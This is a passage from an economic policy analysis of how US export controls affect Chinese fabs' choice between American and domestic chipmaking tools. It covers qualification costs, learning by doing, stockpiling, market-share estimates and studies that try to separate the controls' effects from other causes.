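Ignoring qualification costs and the risk of a cutoff, the domestic etchers are $5 million worse than the American ones, because their $10 million discount doesn't cover the $15 million yield loss. A fab that has approved only the American tool would switch only if the domestic ones became more than $20 million better. A fab that has let its American recipe lapse will go back only if the gain exceeds the cost of requalifying. If requalifying costs $8 million, the fab uses American etchers before the ban and Chinese ones after it ends, although neither machine has changed. If the old recipe is on file and requalifying costs only $2 million, the fab returns to the American etchers.

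Whether a switch to substitute tools is permanent may depend on how quickly a fab's unused recipes for the banned tools become outdated. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found that a commercial aircraft maker's cost data fit a model in which production experience loses its value over time, whereas the simpler model, in which unit costs fall as total output accumulates, did not fit. If chip fabs are similar, a five-year ban will be much harder to undo than a one-year ban, because engineers will have left and the rest of the production line will have changed to work without the banned tool.

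Dixit's reasoning also complicates the decision to leave. Suppose the fab puts the chance of a cut-off at 15 per cent, which makes switching worth $5 million. Within a year, Congress will either pass a bill that raises the chance to 30 per cent or drop it, which would reduce the chance to zero. The fab thinks the two outcomes equally likely. If it waits, it will switch only if the bill passes, when switching is worth $35 million. Waiting is therefore worth an average of $17.5 million, compared with $5 million for switching now, provided the ban doesn't arrive in the meantime.

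That proviso matters a great deal when qualification takes 18 to 24 months, and a nervous fab could reasonably start at once. But because waiting has value, vague unease about American rules should prompt fewer fabs to act than the 12.5 per cent threshold implies. This may be one reason Applied Materials could report a steady share where it was still free to sell.

### Wafers as trial data

The result of the example depends largely on whether the yield loss falls from $15 million to $5 million. Kenneth Arrow's 1962 theory of learning by doing offers a reason to think it might. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, recounts that Arrow was struck by the engineer T. P. Wright's 1936 finding that the labour needed to build the *N*th airframe fell in proportion to *N* to the power of minus one-third. Each doubling of output cut the hours by about 21 per cent,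 and an eightfold increase halved them. Bown and Wang (2024) describe learning by doing as important in chipmaking too.

The airframe curve gives a rough sense of the quantities, though an etcher is unlikely to follow it exactly. On that curve, cutting the yield loss to a third would take 27 times as much experience. If the tool had already processed 10,000 production wafers, it would need a total of 270,000, which a single large fab running 40,000 wafers a month could supply for one process step in about seven months if it cooperated. Cutting the loss to a third again would take more than seven million wafers, or about fifteen years at the same fab, so later progress requires many fabs.

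Production wafers are valuable because a toolmaker can't get the same information in its own laboratory. It can etch and measure test patterns, but it seldom owns the hundreds of other machines needed to finish a chip, so it can't see how its etch affects the final yield. It also needs many wafers to find rare faults. A fault that ruins one wafer in a thousand will not appear in nine out of ten trials of 100 wafers. In a trial of 3,000 wafers, the chance of missing it falls to about one in twenty, but at $3,000 a wafer, the fab would be putting $9 million worth of output through an unproven machine. Some faults also appear only after months of use, when chamber parts begin to wear.

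The fab that runs the trial bears this cost, but the toolmaker and all its later customers share the benefit, so each fab would prefer another to go first. Klemperer describes the same difficulty in markets with network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Too few buyers adopt such a product, and it can fail because everyone expects it to and so nobody adopts it.

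An export ban can break this deadlock. If many fabs lose the American tool at about the same time, none can wait for a better-tested Chinese one, and together they supply the wafers its maker lacked. This is the most persuasive part of the toolmakers' case, since state funding alone can't easily buy the experience gained from processing those wafers. Controls may also increase research spending. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Chinese firms affected by a 2007 US rule raised theirs by 49.1 per cent.

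Learning depends on more than volume, though. Arrow concluded, in Geanakoplos's summary, that people learn from solving new problems and not from repeating old ones. A toolmaker whose machine processes a million wafers with the same mature recipe may confirm that the machine is reliable, but it won't learn much about etching the deep, narrow holes in advanced memory chips. Benkard likewise found that only some of the aircraft maker's experience transferred.

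The Semiconductor Industry Association claims that controls on advanced tools alone do little for Chinese toolmakers because they open only a small market, which is probably right when measured in machines sold. But an advanced fab that has lost its American supplier brings its Chinese supplier harder problems than a mature fab would, and has a strong reason to help solve them. Chinese toolmakers could therefore learn more per wafer under a narrow control than under a broad one, even though their tools would process far fewer wafers.

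### Second cut-offs, new nodes and new lock-in

Reinsch and colleagues doubted that relaxing the rules would restore Chinese trust in American suppliers. They may be right, but a fab with an approved substitute doesn't need much trust to buy American again. Suppose a second ban would cost such a fab $20 million in delays and poorer yield, compared with $200 million for an unprepared fab. Each percentage point of risk then adds $0.2 million to the expected cost of choosing the American tool, instead of $2 million. If the domestic etchers are still $5 million worse and the American recipe is still current, the fab should go back to the American supplier unless it puts the chance of another ban above 25 per cent.

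The fab can risk returning to its American supplier because it has prepared for the next ban. To stay prepared, it has to keep using the domestic tool, since the tool's approval loses value each year it sits unused. The fab will probably split its orders, so that the American company recovers some of its former sales and the Chinese company keeps enough to remain a credible alternative.

The chance of a second ban may also fall as the domestic tool improves. Apart from a fixed list of tools, the Senate text of the MATCH Act covers only those that China and the other countries of concern cannot yet match. A fab whose Chinese supplier has caught up could then expect fewer restrictions on the equivalent American tool.

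Approval covers one step at one node. When the fab develops its next process, it must write new recipes and qualify whichever machine it chooses, so it spends the $20 million either way. Old approvals no longer protect either the American or the Chinese supplier. If the step is harder and the domestic tools' yield loss rises to $30 million, the American tools are better by $20 million after the discount. A fab could therefore sensibly keep buying Chinese etchers for its older lines and choose American ones for the new line.

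Here, however, the fab is again fully exposed to a cut-off, because it has no approved substitute for the new step. If an unprepared cut-off would again cost $200 million, a 10 per cent chance of one is enough to make the domestic tool the better choice. This threshold is lower than the original 12.5 per cent, even though the domestic tool now performs much worse, because the fab has to pay for qualification whichever tool it buys. Threats of new controls should therefore influence a fab more while it is designing a process than when the line is already running.

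Chinese toolmakers can also lock in their customers. Once production has cut the yield loss to $5 million, a Chinese supplier could withdraw its whole $10 million discount and charge up to $3 million more than the American company before a fab that would have to spend $8 million requalifying the American tool gained by leaving. Farrell and Klemperer describe this pattern of cheap introductory offers followed by higher prices. If the fab keeps the American recipe current, its Chinese supplier must still offer a discount of at least $5 million to offset the remaining yield loss.

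American suppliers can use the same method to return. If the recipe is still current, a price cut of a little more than $5 million on the ten tools would win the order. If the recipe has lapsed, the cut would have to be more than $13 million. A company might recover its market share after a ban and still earn less than before, because its customers could now bargain. Much of that loss would show up in profit margins rather than sales figures.

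### How strict a control should be

A government that expects fabs to behave this way has to consider their response when it designs a control. Jiho Yoon and colleagues modelled this problem using game theory in *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (2026). According to Ansari's summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), controls that are too strict speed up the rival's innovation, while controls that are too lax let the rival get around them. The summary omits the model's assumptions, so a regulator cannot use it to determine where "too strict" begins.

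The result applies to chipmaking tools only if stricter controls both make Chinese firms invest more in substitutes and make evasion harder. Both effects are plausible. A stricter control does more damage to an unprepared fab, so switching becomes worthwhile at a lower risk of being cut off. Looser controls leave room for evasion, such as Huawei's purchases through affiliates.

But controls can be strict on parts as well as on finished tools. Suppose controls on American parts make the domestic etchers less reliable and raise their yield loss from $15 million to $25 million. The fab's break-even risk then rises from 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. If the ban on tools ended while the parts were still restricted, the American tools would be $15 million better instead of $5 million. The size of this effect depends on whether Chinese toolmakers can find the parts elsewhere.

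Cooperation among suppliers also matters. In Park's (2021) *A Model of the Chip War*, a sanction that exploits a supply-chain chokepoint encourages less productive firms to enter the market. Unless almost all existing and new firms cooperate, the sanction fails and helps foreign firms at the expense of domestic ones. The less productive entrants resemble the maker of the second-best etcher, whom no fab would have considered while the best one was available. A government can pressure Japanese toolmakers to cooperate, but it has no such leverage over Chinese toolmakers, the entrants that matter most here.

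China faces a similar choice over rare earths, metals that other countries depend on it to refine. Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* models a game in which China either exports or restricts, and the rest of the world either accepts its dependence or invests in its own supply. It argues that China may favour only temporary restrictions. A short restriction is attractive because it can end before buyers have built an alternative.

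Resuming exports would probably do less to restore a supplier's position in chipmaking tools than in refining. A new refinery outside China has to cover its running costs every year after cheap Chinese exports resume, and may close. A fab that has qualified a domestic etcher has already paid most of the cost of an alternative, and can maintain that alternative by running a few machines. If a ban ended within a year, most fabs would be halfway through qualification, and many might abandon the work. The main American controls on advanced fabs have been in force since October 2022, more than twice as long as qualification reportedly takes.

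## What sales and market-share figures show

Qualifying a new tool can take two years, so 2025 sales are the first that could clearly show whether advanced lines changed suppliers after the October 2022 controls. Chinese toolmakers gained share that year in most types of wafer-processing tool, but foreign companies still received more than three-quarters of Chinese fabs' spending.

### Shares of the world market

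The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tracks each country's share of world sales by type of tool. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, put Chinese companies' share in 2025 at 12.6 per cent in polishing, 10.2 per cent in etch and clean, 9.8 per cent in deposition and 0.2 per cent in lithography. Their largest gain that year was 2.8 percentage points in ion implanters, where they had lost share over the previous five years. Their share in deposition rose by 2.4 points. In tools for assembly, testing and packaging, which handle chips after the wafer is finished, Chinese companies lost share in every major category.

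CSET's earlier analysis, covering 2019 to 2024, found that the Chinese share of deposition rose from 2 to 7 per cent and the Chinese share of etch and clean from under 3 to almost 9 per cent. Since then, growth has sped up in deposition and continued at roughly the same pace in etch and clean. The lithography share barely changed in either period. The polishing share gained eight points over the five years, essentially all between 2022 and 2023, when it rose from 1.5 to almost 11 per cent. If polishers take as long to qualify as etchers, fabs must have begun testing many of those machines before the October 2022 controls. Polishers may take less time, since CSET describes them as simpler than other fabrication tools.

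Between 2019 and 2024, American companies' share of the worldwide market fell by seven percentage points in polishing tools and four in dry etch tools, which use gases instead of liquids. They kept about 60 per cent of each market. Their share in deposition tools held steady at about 61 per cent, while Japan lost roughly what China gained. Because these shares are worldwide, an American company could lose a Chinese customer, win a Taiwanese one and end the year with the same share. CSET's data do not record where each machine went.

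The broad categories also combine easy tools with hard ones. In 2024 Chinese companies had about 10 per cent of the market for physical vapour deposition, a common way of coating wafers, but less than 1 per cent for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time and is critical on the most advanced lines.

### The share inside China

Chinese toolmakers sell mainly at home, so their world shares understate their position there. China bought about 37 per cent of the world's chipmaking tools in 2025, according to figures from the industry association SEMI reported by the Chinese site Xinzhixun (2026) in *Localisation Doubles in Four Years as Japan's Chip-Tool Giants Stall in China*. If Chinese companies sold nothing abroad, their 9.8 per cent share of the world deposition market would equal about 26 per cent of China's market, and their 10.2 per cent share of the world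 etch and clean market would equal about 28 per cent.

Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) give similar figures in *China Semicap*, a note from the brokerage Bernstein, with 27 per cent for deposition and 31 per cent for dry etch. They estimate that the Chinese share of spending on all wafer-processing tools rose from 16 per cent in 2024 to 21 per cent in 2025. The research company MIR, which Xinzhixun also cites, puts the 2025 share at 21 per cent too, up from 10 per cent in 2021.

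Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives a slightly higher localisation rate of 23.2 per cent, up from 8 per cent in 2021, and forecasts 39 per cent for 2030. The rate may be higher because Yole, a market research firm, also covers test equipment, and MIR puts the Chinese share of packaging and test tools at 36 per cent. Yole's breakdown by tool comes from a companion report, *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*.

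| Tool | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 (CSET) | Chinese share of spending in China, 2025 (Bernstein) | Chinese share of spending in China, 2025 (Yole) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | – | over 30% |
| Etch and clean | 10.2% | 31% (dry etch only) | over 30% |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 27% | over 30% |
| Implantation | – | 13% | about 12% |
| Inspection | – | 10% | about 12% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | – | under 5% |

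In 2024 Reinsch and colleagues cited inspection and implantation as exceptions to China's progress. Bernstein estimates that a year later Chinese companies' sales had grown by 63 per cent in inspection and 86 per cent in doping, the category that includes implanters, and that their share of the Chinese market had reached a tenth in both for the first time. Their sales in cleaning, an early Chinese success, grew by only 8 per cent.

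### Spending, machines and tenders

Many articles give a much higher localisation rate for 2025, 35 per cent. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) attributes this figure to the China Semiconductor Industry Association and compares it with an official target of 30 per cent. Lee's *One in Three Tools in Chinese Fabs Is "Made in China"* (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, explains that the Chinese research firm JW Insights uses both the 35 per cent figure and the lower one, about 23 per cent. Chinese toolmakers received about 23 per cent of the money that Chinese companies spent on new tools that year, and supplied 35 per cent of the tools installed in those companies' fabs.

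Suppose a fab spends $100 million on ten machines: one foreign lithography machine at $50 million, five other foreign machines at $6 million each and four Chinese machines at $5 million each. Chinese toolmakers receive 20 per cent of the spending but supply 40 per cent of the machines. If the fab ordered the lithography machine and one other foreign machine directly and put the remaining eight out to tender, Chinese toolmakers won half the tenders.

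Lee describes the 35 per cent as a share of all the tools installed in Chinese fabs. That is hard to believe, because the share was 25 per cent a year earlier and an installed base changes slowly. If the fabs had 100 tools, 25 of them Chinese, and added 20 more, 17 of the 20 would have to be Chinese for the share to reach 35 per cent. Chinese companies would have supplied 85 per cent of the new tools for only 23 per cent of the money, so the average foreign tool would have cost about 19 times as much as the average Chinese one.

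The 35 per cent makes more sense as a share of the tools that fabs installed during 2025. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) also fits this reading. Foreign machines would then have cost about 1.8 times as much as Chinese ones on average. On this reading, about two-thirds of the machines installed in 2025 were still foreign, and the foreign share of all installed machines is higher.

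The high figures for individual tools may also mislead. TrendForce cites a Chinese share of 18 per cent in lithography, while Yole puts it below 5 per cent. TrendForce also reports that state-backed buyers placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography tools and components in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan in total, or roughly $300,000 an order. That is far too little for a production lithography machine, so a count that includes such orders would greatly overstate how much lithography equipment Chinese companies can supply.

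Estimates for 2023 range even more widely:

- CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* calculates that Chinese companies supplied 9.6 per cent, by value, of the equipment bought in China. It notes that Bernstein's estimate was 15 per cent.
- IO+'s *Will China's surge in self-reliance hurt Europe and the US?* gives more than 40 per cent, up from 21 per cent in 2022. The number came from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, which had it from the Korean daily Hankyoreh, which was quoting the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy.
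- Huatai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, found that domestic companies won 47.25 per cent of 182 tenders from January to August, according to Marianas Variety's *Chinese chip equipment makers grab market share as US tightens curbs*.

The 40 per cent is almost certainly not a share of spending, because every estimate of that share for 2025 is far lower. The tender count, which the Semiconductor Industry Association cited to regulators, is real but unstable, and rose from 36.3 per cent in March and April to 62 per cent in July and August. With perhaps 45 tenders in a typical two months, one or two fabs' buying plans could have changed it substantially. Huatai itself later put the domestic share of the equipment market at 21 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025).

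The number of machines is arguably a better guide to lock-in than their price, because a fab has to qualify cheap tools as well as expensive ones. But a single approval can cover forty identical etchers, and none of these series includes the number of approvals.

### What foreign companies still sell

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had combined revenue of nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* gives $8.53 billion for Applied, $6.21 billion for Lam and $4.01 billion for KLA, about a third of each company's sales. Yole gives all Chinese toolmakers combined 23.2 per cent of a $46.7 billion market, or about $10.8 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates the American companies' lead, because their revenue includes parts and service.

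The 2025 fall in China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States largely reflects where American toolmakers make their machines. These imports fell by more than 34 per cent to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis of customs data republished as KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. American toolmakers have built factories in both countries.

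Bernstein's figures for 2025 also allow a check on Applied's statement that it was holding its share where it could still compete. Applied reported that the part of the Chinese market closed to it grew from 10 to just over 20 per cent. If the total market was flat, the part still open to Applied shrank by 11 per cent or slightly more. Applied's revenue in China fell by 12 per cent in 2025, about what a steady share would produce, though its fiscal year doesn't exactly match the calendar year.

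Lam's revenue in China rose by 36 per cent in 2025, even though Lam is a leading maker of etchers and etch is one of Chinese toolmakers' strongest segments. Lin and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to demand from makers of advanced logic chips, where Lam has a larger share, and note that most dry etch tools are not banned. Since the end-use control forbids sales to fabs that make advanced chips, at least some of these machines presumably went to sites classed as mature under the rules. If this explanation is right, customers with strong reason to fear a cut-off still chose American etchers when they could get them. That would count against the claim that fear drives fabs away from American tools, unless they were buying ahead of a ban.

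The claim looks stronger over a longer period. From 2018 to 2024, Tokyo Electron's revenue in China grew by 25 per cent a year, nearly quadrupling, while Applied's grew by 12 per cent a year, roughly doubling, and Lam's by 15 per cent. Lin and colleagues conclude that Chinese fabs cared more about replacing American tools than about buying Chinese ones.

Japan's advantage has since faded. Xinzhixun reports that the five largest Japanese toolmakers' sales in China fell by 12 per cent in the year to March 2026, the first fall on record. Sales at the three that make wafer-processing tools fell by 20 per cent. China's total spending on chipmaking equipment was flat in 2025, at about $49 billion, so Chinese companies probably took some of the orders the Japanese firms lost. American sales have recovered. Applied Materials' sales in China rose to about $2.1 billion in the quarter to April 2026,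 from roughly $1.8 billion a year earlier.

### Stockpiling

A fab that expects a ban can buy next year's machines now, which raises foreign companies' sales before the ban and lowers them afterwards. CSIS recounts that in July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Many of the machines were probably not yet installed. A month later, a Lam executive spoke of "inventory stocking".

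The best later evidence comes from foreign companies that face little Chinese competition. ASML's revenue in China grew by 32 per cent a year between 2018 and 2024, and KLA's by 28 per cent. In 2025 both companies' revenue there fell by a high single-digit percentage. Chinese rivals could not have taken that much business from them, so Lin and colleagues infer that fabs had bought tools early.

Stockpiling also distorts the localisation rate. Suppose a fab installs 100 machines a year, 20 Chinese and 80 foreign, all at the same price. If it buys 40 of the second year's foreign machines in the first year, the Chinese share of its spending is 14 per cent in the first year and 33 per cent in the second, although the mix of machines it installs does not change. This effect could explain some of the rise in the localisation rate from 16 to 21 per cent in 2025. But Chinese companies' sales also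 rose, by 67 per cent in deposition and 37 per cent in dry etch, which the end of stockpiling of foreign machines cannot explain by itself.

A fab with machines in storage can also put off qualifying substitutes, because it already has an approved recipe for the stored machines. In September 2026 several outlets reported that Chinese chipmakers had built up a three-year buffer. *Chinese Memory Makers CXMT and YMTC Have Bought ASML Lithography Machines Three Years Ahead* (Dexter, 2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, attributes the report to the *Financial Times*. The buffer consists of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, the generations before EUV, and should cover about three years of expansion at CXMT and YMTC. It does not include etchers, deposition tools or purchases by other chipmakers.

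CXMT and YMTC stocked up on lithography machines, the hardest tools to replace. China's Yuliangsheng hopes to build up to 12 deep-ultraviolet machines by the end of 2026, but Dexter writes that Chinese fabs want them less than ASML's proven ones. A new ban on sales would therefore not force either memory maker to qualify a Chinese lithography machine until about 2029. A ban on service could do so sooner, because stored machines still need installation and parts. Parts already seem to be scarce in some places. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese fabs were taking consumable parts from one machine to repair others.

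So far, fear of controls has increased a foreign supplier's lithography sales without weakening its lock-in. The delay also gives Chinese toolmakers three more years to improve before these customers have to depend on them.

### Record revenue and a price war

Naura, China's largest toolmaker, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020. Hsiao (2026) found in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 per cent in the first half of 2026. Li (2026) reported in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that orders now run into 2027, though late component deliveries may delay the revenue.

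Some of this demand has little to do with export controls. The AI boom has stretched delivery times at leading foreign toolmakers to as long as 24 months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge* (2026), and Chinese companies can deliver sooner. The profits in that headline also deserve some suspicion, because Hsiao found that the two largest jumps in reported profit depended heavily on items unrelated to selling equipment.

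Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, has mostly been falling. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2025 it fell 1.9 percentage points to 39.2 per cent at AMEC, which mainly makes etchers, and 5.7 points to 44.4 per cent at ACM Research, which makes cleaning tools. The analyst Charles Shi told Nikkei Asia that Chinese toolmakers may have entered a "race to the bottom" by undercutting each other's prices.

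Wang Zhiyue, secretary-general of a Chinese equipment industry association, said in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* that many types of chipmaking tool have more than ten or even twenty Chinese developers with similar products. Even lithography has about ten. Wang expects three to five years of "growing pain". Naura and AMEC have already begun buying smaller rivals.

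A company whose margins fall can still have more money for research if its revenue grows fast enough. AMEC's revenue grew by 36.6 per cent in 2025, so its gross profit still rose by about 30 per cent, from roughly 3.7 to 4.9 billion yuan. ACM Research's revenue grew by only 15 per cent, and its gross profit stayed near $400 million. A long price war would therefore hurt cleaning-tool makers like ACM well before it stopped AMEC from improving its etchers.

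Crowding could do more damage by dividing the production experience that toolmakers need. On the airframe learning curve, a company that processes a tenth of the wafers has more than twice the yield loss of one that processes them all. But most of the Chinese toolmakers sell very little. Lin and colleagues estimate that AMEC has 47 per cent and Naura 48 per cent of Chinese companies' sales in dry etch, and that Naura has 65 per cent in deposition. A few companies therefore still get most of the experience in these segments, where Chinese tools have made the largest inroads.

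A price war makes switching more attractive to a fab. In the earlier example of ten etchers, doubling the Chinese discount to $20 million would lower the risk of a cut-off at which switching breaks even from 12.5 to 7.5 per cent. Chinese toolmakers may also be accepting low margins now to win positions that will bring repeat orders, as Farrell and Klemperer's theory predicts. Piotech, which makes deposition tools, nearly doubled its revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Yet its net income fell by 27 per cent in the first half, partly because of the cost of new products that customers were still validating, so suppliers evidently bear some of the cost of qualification.

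### New lines or replaced machines

None of these figures show whether a Chinese tool displaced a foreign one in a process of record. Sales data count twenty Chinese etchers the same way whether a fab uses them to replace American etchers on a working line or to equip a new line for mature chips.

When a fab chooses Chinese etchers for a new line, the American supplier can lose an order it would normally have expected, since chipmakers so often reuse approved recipes. But if the new line makes a different product, or the fab had never approved an American tool for it, the supplier had no lock-in there. CSIS found that the equipment Chinese companies sold in 2023 was almost entirely for older chips. Officials have also reportedly told chipmakers, under an unpublished rule, to buy at least half the tools for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, which would raise the domestic share even if no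 fab replaced any existing machines.

Yole's totals are more consistent with market expansion than with Chinese tools replacing foreign ones. Its figures imply that Chinese toolmakers' sales at home rose from about $2.4 billion in 2021 to $10.8 billion in 2025, while foreign companies' combined sales in China rose from about $27.6 billion to $35.9 billion. The market grew by more than half, and Chinese companies captured roughly half of that growth.

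In 2025 alone, however, the market was flat and the Chinese share rose from 16 to 21 per cent by Bernstein's figures, which implies that foreign sales fell by about 6 per cent. Either the replacement of foreign tools or fabs working through their stockpiles could explain that fall.

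## Studies that try to separate the controls from other causes

Chinese toolmakers have more than doubled their share of the home market since 2021. To find out how much of that gain the controls caused, researchers estimate what would have happened without them. They base the estimate on China's record before the controls or on companies and products that the controls did not cover.

### A policy older than the controls

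Gregory Allen of CSIS makes the fullest case that substitution had other causes, in ten judgements from late 2024. He first argues that Beijing wanted to replace foreign tools long before Washington restricted them. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology and started state "mega projects" to achieve it. In 2015 a state advisory committee set dated targets in its roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's industrial plan.

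| Target in the 2015 roadmap | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Half of the equipment for 90–32 nanometre processes to be Chinese | Before 2020 |
| Half of 90-nanometre lithography machines to be Chinese | Before 2020 |
| 30 per cent of the equipment for 20–14 nanometre processes to be Chinese | Before 2025 |
| Chinese production of immersion lithography machines | Before 2025 |
| Chinese production of EUV lithography machines | Before 2030 |

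The Chinese government was also funding toolmakers before the October 2022 controls. The national chip fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

Results lagged well behind the targets. The House Select Committee on the CCP puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 6 per cent in 2020, fourteen years after the science plan, and at 14 per cent in 2023. In 2025 the committee wrote that China still had no commercially viable immersion machine. The old goal alone therefore doesn't explain why sales took off when they did. Either the policy took years to work, which is plausible for machines this complex, or something else changed around 2020.

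Allen looked for such a change in research spending but found none. The eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers had been raising their research budgets extremely fast since 2015, and raised them somewhat more slowly after 2021. Their sales also grew rapidly before and after the controls, during a boom in Chinese demand for equipment. If the October 2022 rules had set off a boom in toolmaking, growth should have sped up.

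Allen suggests two reasons it slowed instead. Officials and fabs may already have wanted domestic tools about as much as they could, while the new rules cut domestic toolmakers off from American parts and experts. Or fabs may have spent their money stockpiling foreign machines. He acknowledges that he can't settle the matter from the figures.

Comparisons that use growth in research spending in 2019–2021 as a baseline are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. First, percentage growth tends to fall as a budget gets larger. A company that starts at 100 million yuan and adds another 100 million every year grows by 100 per cent in the second year and by 20 per cent in the sixth. The second and bigger problem is that the baseline starts too late. American restrictions began to alarm Chinese companies in April 2018, when Washington barred American companies from selling to ZTE, so spending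 in 2019–2021 doesn't show what China would have done without controls. Only spending before 2018 does, and the toolmakers were very small then.

### Solar equipment, which nobody controlled

The United States never restricted exports of machines for making solar cells, yet China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. Naura is a leading Chinese supplier of both solar and chip equipment. Allen concludes that Chinese toolmakers don't need a foreign ban to displace foreign rivals. He thinks they have progressed more slowly in chip tools mainly because those machines are much more complex.

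The solar case refutes the strongest version of the toolmakers' argument, that Chinese customers would have stayed with American suppliers if Washington had not restricted the trade. It doesn't show how much the controls mattered, because solar and chip equipment differ in complexity as well as in how governments treated them. Lock-in was probably also weaker in solar from the start. A solar cell goes through far fewer steps than a chip, so a new machine can ruin less earlier work and costs less to qualify.

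Allen draws a second lesson from electric cars. Tesla's Shanghai factory now buys more than 95 per cent of its parts locally, and the Chinese suppliers it helped to develop also supply its competitors. Before October 2022, something similar was happening in chipmaking. American companies could generally sell parts and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers, and industry sources told CSIS that foreign toolmakers sometimes did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients.

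Without controls, then, Chinese fabs would have had less reason to want domestic tools, but Chinese toolmakers would have had more foreign help building them. Allen thinks the controls have both helped and hindered Chinese firms, at different times and in different ways.

### Wanting a tool and being able to make one

Allen concedes there is strong evidence that the controls increased China's desire for domestic tools, but he insists that desire alone doesn't produce the tools. As evidence of the increase, he notes that Chinese leaders treated the ZTE affair as a turning point and that the central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry. He also notes that Yangtze Memory began replacing its American suppliers in 2019, when no significant US control applied to it.

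The distinction between wanting better tools and being able to build them is clearer for toolmakers than for fabs. A toolmaker can want a better etcher for decades without managing to build one. But a Chinese etcher improves by processing production wafers, which a fab has to be willing to risk. If the controls made fabs more willing, they also helped toolmakers build better etchers. Allen's argument therefore leaves room for the controls to have affected qualification, even if Beijing's goals and subsidies would have been the same without them.

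His trade figures suggest that many customers found an easier way to protect themselves than changing tools. In 2016, the three big US toolmakers' equipment sales in China were 1.1 times the value of the equipment exported there from the United States. The ratio rose to 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the companies first moved shipments abroad because some US rules covered only exports from the United States. The sources added that Chinese customers had more recently begun to insist on shipment from other countries and on supply chains without US citizens, so that they could keep buying American machines while avoiding US law.

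The same three companies' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024. Allen sees the controls as continuing an approach that began in 2019. He thinks they mostly shifted sales, with China buying more mature tools and fewer advanced ones, and fabs elsewhere buying the advanced tools instead. He also doubts that any change in American policy would now persuade China to give up on substitution.

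### The 50 per cent rule

The reported order to buy half of the tools for new capacity from Chinese suppliers could raise the Chinese share even if no fab feared losing its American supplier. Whether the order is a rival explanation or an effect of the controls depends on why officials imposed it. The 2015 roadmap already aimed at half for older processes. But Reinsch and colleagues found that fabs had often ignored such guidance until American restrictions gave them a reason to follow it, and officials who have watched Washington cut off one company after another have more reason to enforce it. The controls therefore probably explain some of the enforcement but not the goal itself, and sales data can't show how much each contributed to the Chinese share.

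Beijing needs a quota only if some fabs would otherwise buy fewer Chinese tools than it wants. To the extent that the quota changes what fabs buy, fear of a cut-off was not enough to make them switch.

The quota for Chinese tools also distorts comparisons between types of tool. A fab that has to meet it will start with the machines that are easiest to replace. If officials count machines, the fab can buy a few more Chinese cleaning tools without replacing any of its lithography machines. The cleaning tools would then seem to have been chosen on merit, when the fab was only meeting its quota at the lowest risk. If Washington lifts its controls, the quota will remain until Beijing drops it.

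### Firms on the lists and firms off them

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing companies that the controls hit with similar companies that they didn't. Crosignani, Han and colleagues did this in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study for the New York Federal Reserve that they revised and retitled *Securing Technological Leadership?* in February 2025.

The researchers collected the names of 732 Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two related US lists. They found 92 of these organisations, and 358 American firms that supplied them, in a commercial database of business relationships. They then compared American firms whose Chinese customers had been listed with firms of similar size in the same industry whose Chinese customers had not. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after it, using data up to late 2023.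 They also made a similar comparison between listed Chinese firms and unlisted ones that bought from the United States.

| Outcome after a listing | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| American suppliers' ended ties with Chinese customers that were not listed | Up 50–75% |
| American suppliers' new ties with Chinese customers | Down 38–41% |
| Listed Chinese firms' new ties with Chinese suppliers | Up 49–60% |
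| Revenue of listed firms' suppliers in US-allied countries | Up 14–17% |

The study's text puts the fall in new ties at 60 to 68 per cent, but its regression coefficients imply the smaller figures shown here. Non-American suppliers' revenue rises much less, by 3 to 5 per cent, when the sample includes countries that are not US allies. The profits of non-American suppliers did not change significantly.

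The finding about unlisted customers appears to support the industry's claim that American suppliers lose business the rules do not cover, though the data do not show who ended each relationship. Crosignani and colleagues think American suppliers often withdrew because they feared further controls or worried that an unlisted customer would pass their goods to a listed one. If so, much of the loss came from the suppliers' caution rather than from Chinese fabs designing out American products.

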